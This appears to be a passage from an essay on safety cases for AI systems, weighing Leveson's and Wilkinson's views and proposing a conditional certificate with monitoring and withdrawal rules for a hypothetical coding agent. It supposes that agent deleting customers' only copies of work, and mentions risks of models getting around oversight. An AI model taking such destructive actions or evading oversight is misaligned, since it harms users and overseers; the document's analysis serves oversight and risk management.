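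Leveson's main example is the British military aircraft Nimrod, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* quotes the inquiry as calling the result a "culture of paper safety". According to Leveson's slides, the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. But *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that Haddon-Cave also wrote that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety", which reads more like a demand for better safety cases than a proposal to abolish them.

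In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson defends safety cases. He was partly defending his own work, since he had worked for the British offshore regulator after the Piper Alpha oil-platform disaster and later helped design Australia's system. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, and says this is why regulators in both countries challenge safety cases so rigorously. He adds that detailed rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

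Wilkinson also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. He says she gave no source for it and that published North Sea data do not support it. He finds her comparison with American nuclear submarines unhelpful, because one organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas many companies run oil platforms that differ greatly. AI systems seem closer to the platforms. They change quickly and companies use them in very different ways, so a fixed code would soon be out of date.

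There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review by the Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the British rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. But the review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, and it doesn't show that accidents became less frequent. The effect of safety cases is hard to isolate because major accidents are rare and have many causes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they treat confirmation bias as a credible objection.

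People also disagree about how far the bias can be removed. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, sees no systematic bias among the assessors he respects, and knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation. This is one person's impression, and a colleague would find it hard to notice a bias that assessors shared.

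In another discussion on the list, titled *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids the problem because the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. This is partly right, but someone still has to design the process, and a company could faithfully run 10,000 required tasks in a sandbox with no valuable data to delete. Preregistration, which OpenAI's researchers used for their GPT-5.4 forecasts, applies the same idea to a single test.

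In the same discussion, Squair (2014) proposed treating a safety case as a hypothesis that somebody else should try to refute. He would trust safety cases more if people with no stake in them reviewed them mercilessly, and more still if the author had to argue that the system was unsafe. The coding company could pay a second team to argue that its agent will destroy customers' work. That team would have a reason to check whether any of the 10,000 tasks gave the agent an incentive to delete the only copy of a customer's work.

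Leveson's own method also starts from what could go wrong. Her slides describe an analysis of how an American missile-defence system might launch by accident. The analysis found so many ways this could happen that testing and deployment stopped for six months, and in many of them every component worked as intended. She considers safety a property of the whole system, so nobody can certify software as safe on its own. For the coding agent, the analysis would have to include the customer's backup schedule and how the customer's staff give instructions, neither of which is part of the language model.

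These objections may apply more strongly to AI, because Wilkinson's defence relies heavily on a regulator and AI mostly lacks one. OpenAI's internal advisory group may review its safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company also uses outside evaluators, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. In December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their systems were about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal left open who would enforce this and what role governments would play.

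In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI alignment researchers have built their safety cases. Their definition of a safety case requires a system to be acceptably safe "in a given context". A result from a simulated deployment doesn't describe that context on its own, so the developer has to state it and give evidence that the test represents it.

### A conditional certificate

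A developer can make a safety case easier to check by turning it into a certificate with conditions. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting what a system did in the sandbox separately from what the developer claims about its deployment, and stating the assumptions that connect the two. The coding company could report the 10,000 clean tasks in its certificate and then make a four-part claim.

1. Scope. The certificate covers one version of the agent, with its present tools and permissions, working on ordinary software projects for customers who keep backups.
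2. Predicted rates. The agent will delete a user's data in about one task in 10,000 and will ask permission before 60 per cent of the file deletions it considers.
3. Monitoring. The company will check for lost files after every task and compare both rates with the predictions.
4. Withdrawal. The company will suspend the agent's power to delete files after the fourth loss of data in the first 10,000 tasks, or as soon as anything in the scope changes.

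The certificate should also state whether it covers use by the company's own staff, since OpenAI's long-running model first failed in internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its assessment of the most serious risks to released models. It applies that assessment to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

The company can calculate how well the withdrawal rule works. If it expects *m* deletions in 10,000 tasks, and deletions are independent, the chance of fewer than four is approximately

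e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6).

| Real deletion rate | Expected deletions in 10,000 tasks | Chance that the rule suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, as predicted | 1 | 2% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 4 | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000, the company's limit | 10 | 99% |

The rule would rarely stop an agent that behaves as predicted, but would almost always stop one whose deletion rate reaches the limit. At that rate, the fourth deletion would come after about 4,000 tasks on average. Four customers would have to restore their files, compared with about a thousand if the company let the agent complete a million tasks.

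The second predicted rate can give an earlier warning. If the agent asks permission before 40 per cent of deletions instead of the predicted 60 per cent, the difference will be clear after about 200 cases, perhaps before anyone has lost a file. The company would then have good reason to distrust the sandbox's forecast of the deletion rate, because the sandbox was wrong about behaviour closely related to the failure.

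The company needs a different rule for continued use. If it restarted the count every 10,000 tasks, an agent that behaved exactly as predicted would have about an 85 per cent chance of being suspended at least once in a million tasks. It could instead count over 100,000 tasks and suspend the agent at the thirtieth deletion. A false alarm would then be extremely unlikely, but if the rate suddenly rose to one in 1,000, about 30 customers would lose data before the company suspended the agent.

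Regular reviews can't replace these conditions. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. At 10,000 tasks a day, the coding agent would complete about 1.8 million tasks in six months, so the company needs reviews triggered by such changes as well as scheduled ones.

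The certificate also depends on the company noticing failures soon after they happen. If customers discover a missing file only when they need it months later, the company will keep recording zero failures while more files are lost.

This approach suits only failures that the company can tolerate a few times, such as losing a customer's file, where it can restore the file from a backup and apologize. If a single failure could irreparably harm many people, withdrawing the system after the fourth would be too late. The company would then need safeguards that it can verify before release, and it would have to withhold the system if it couldn't verify them.
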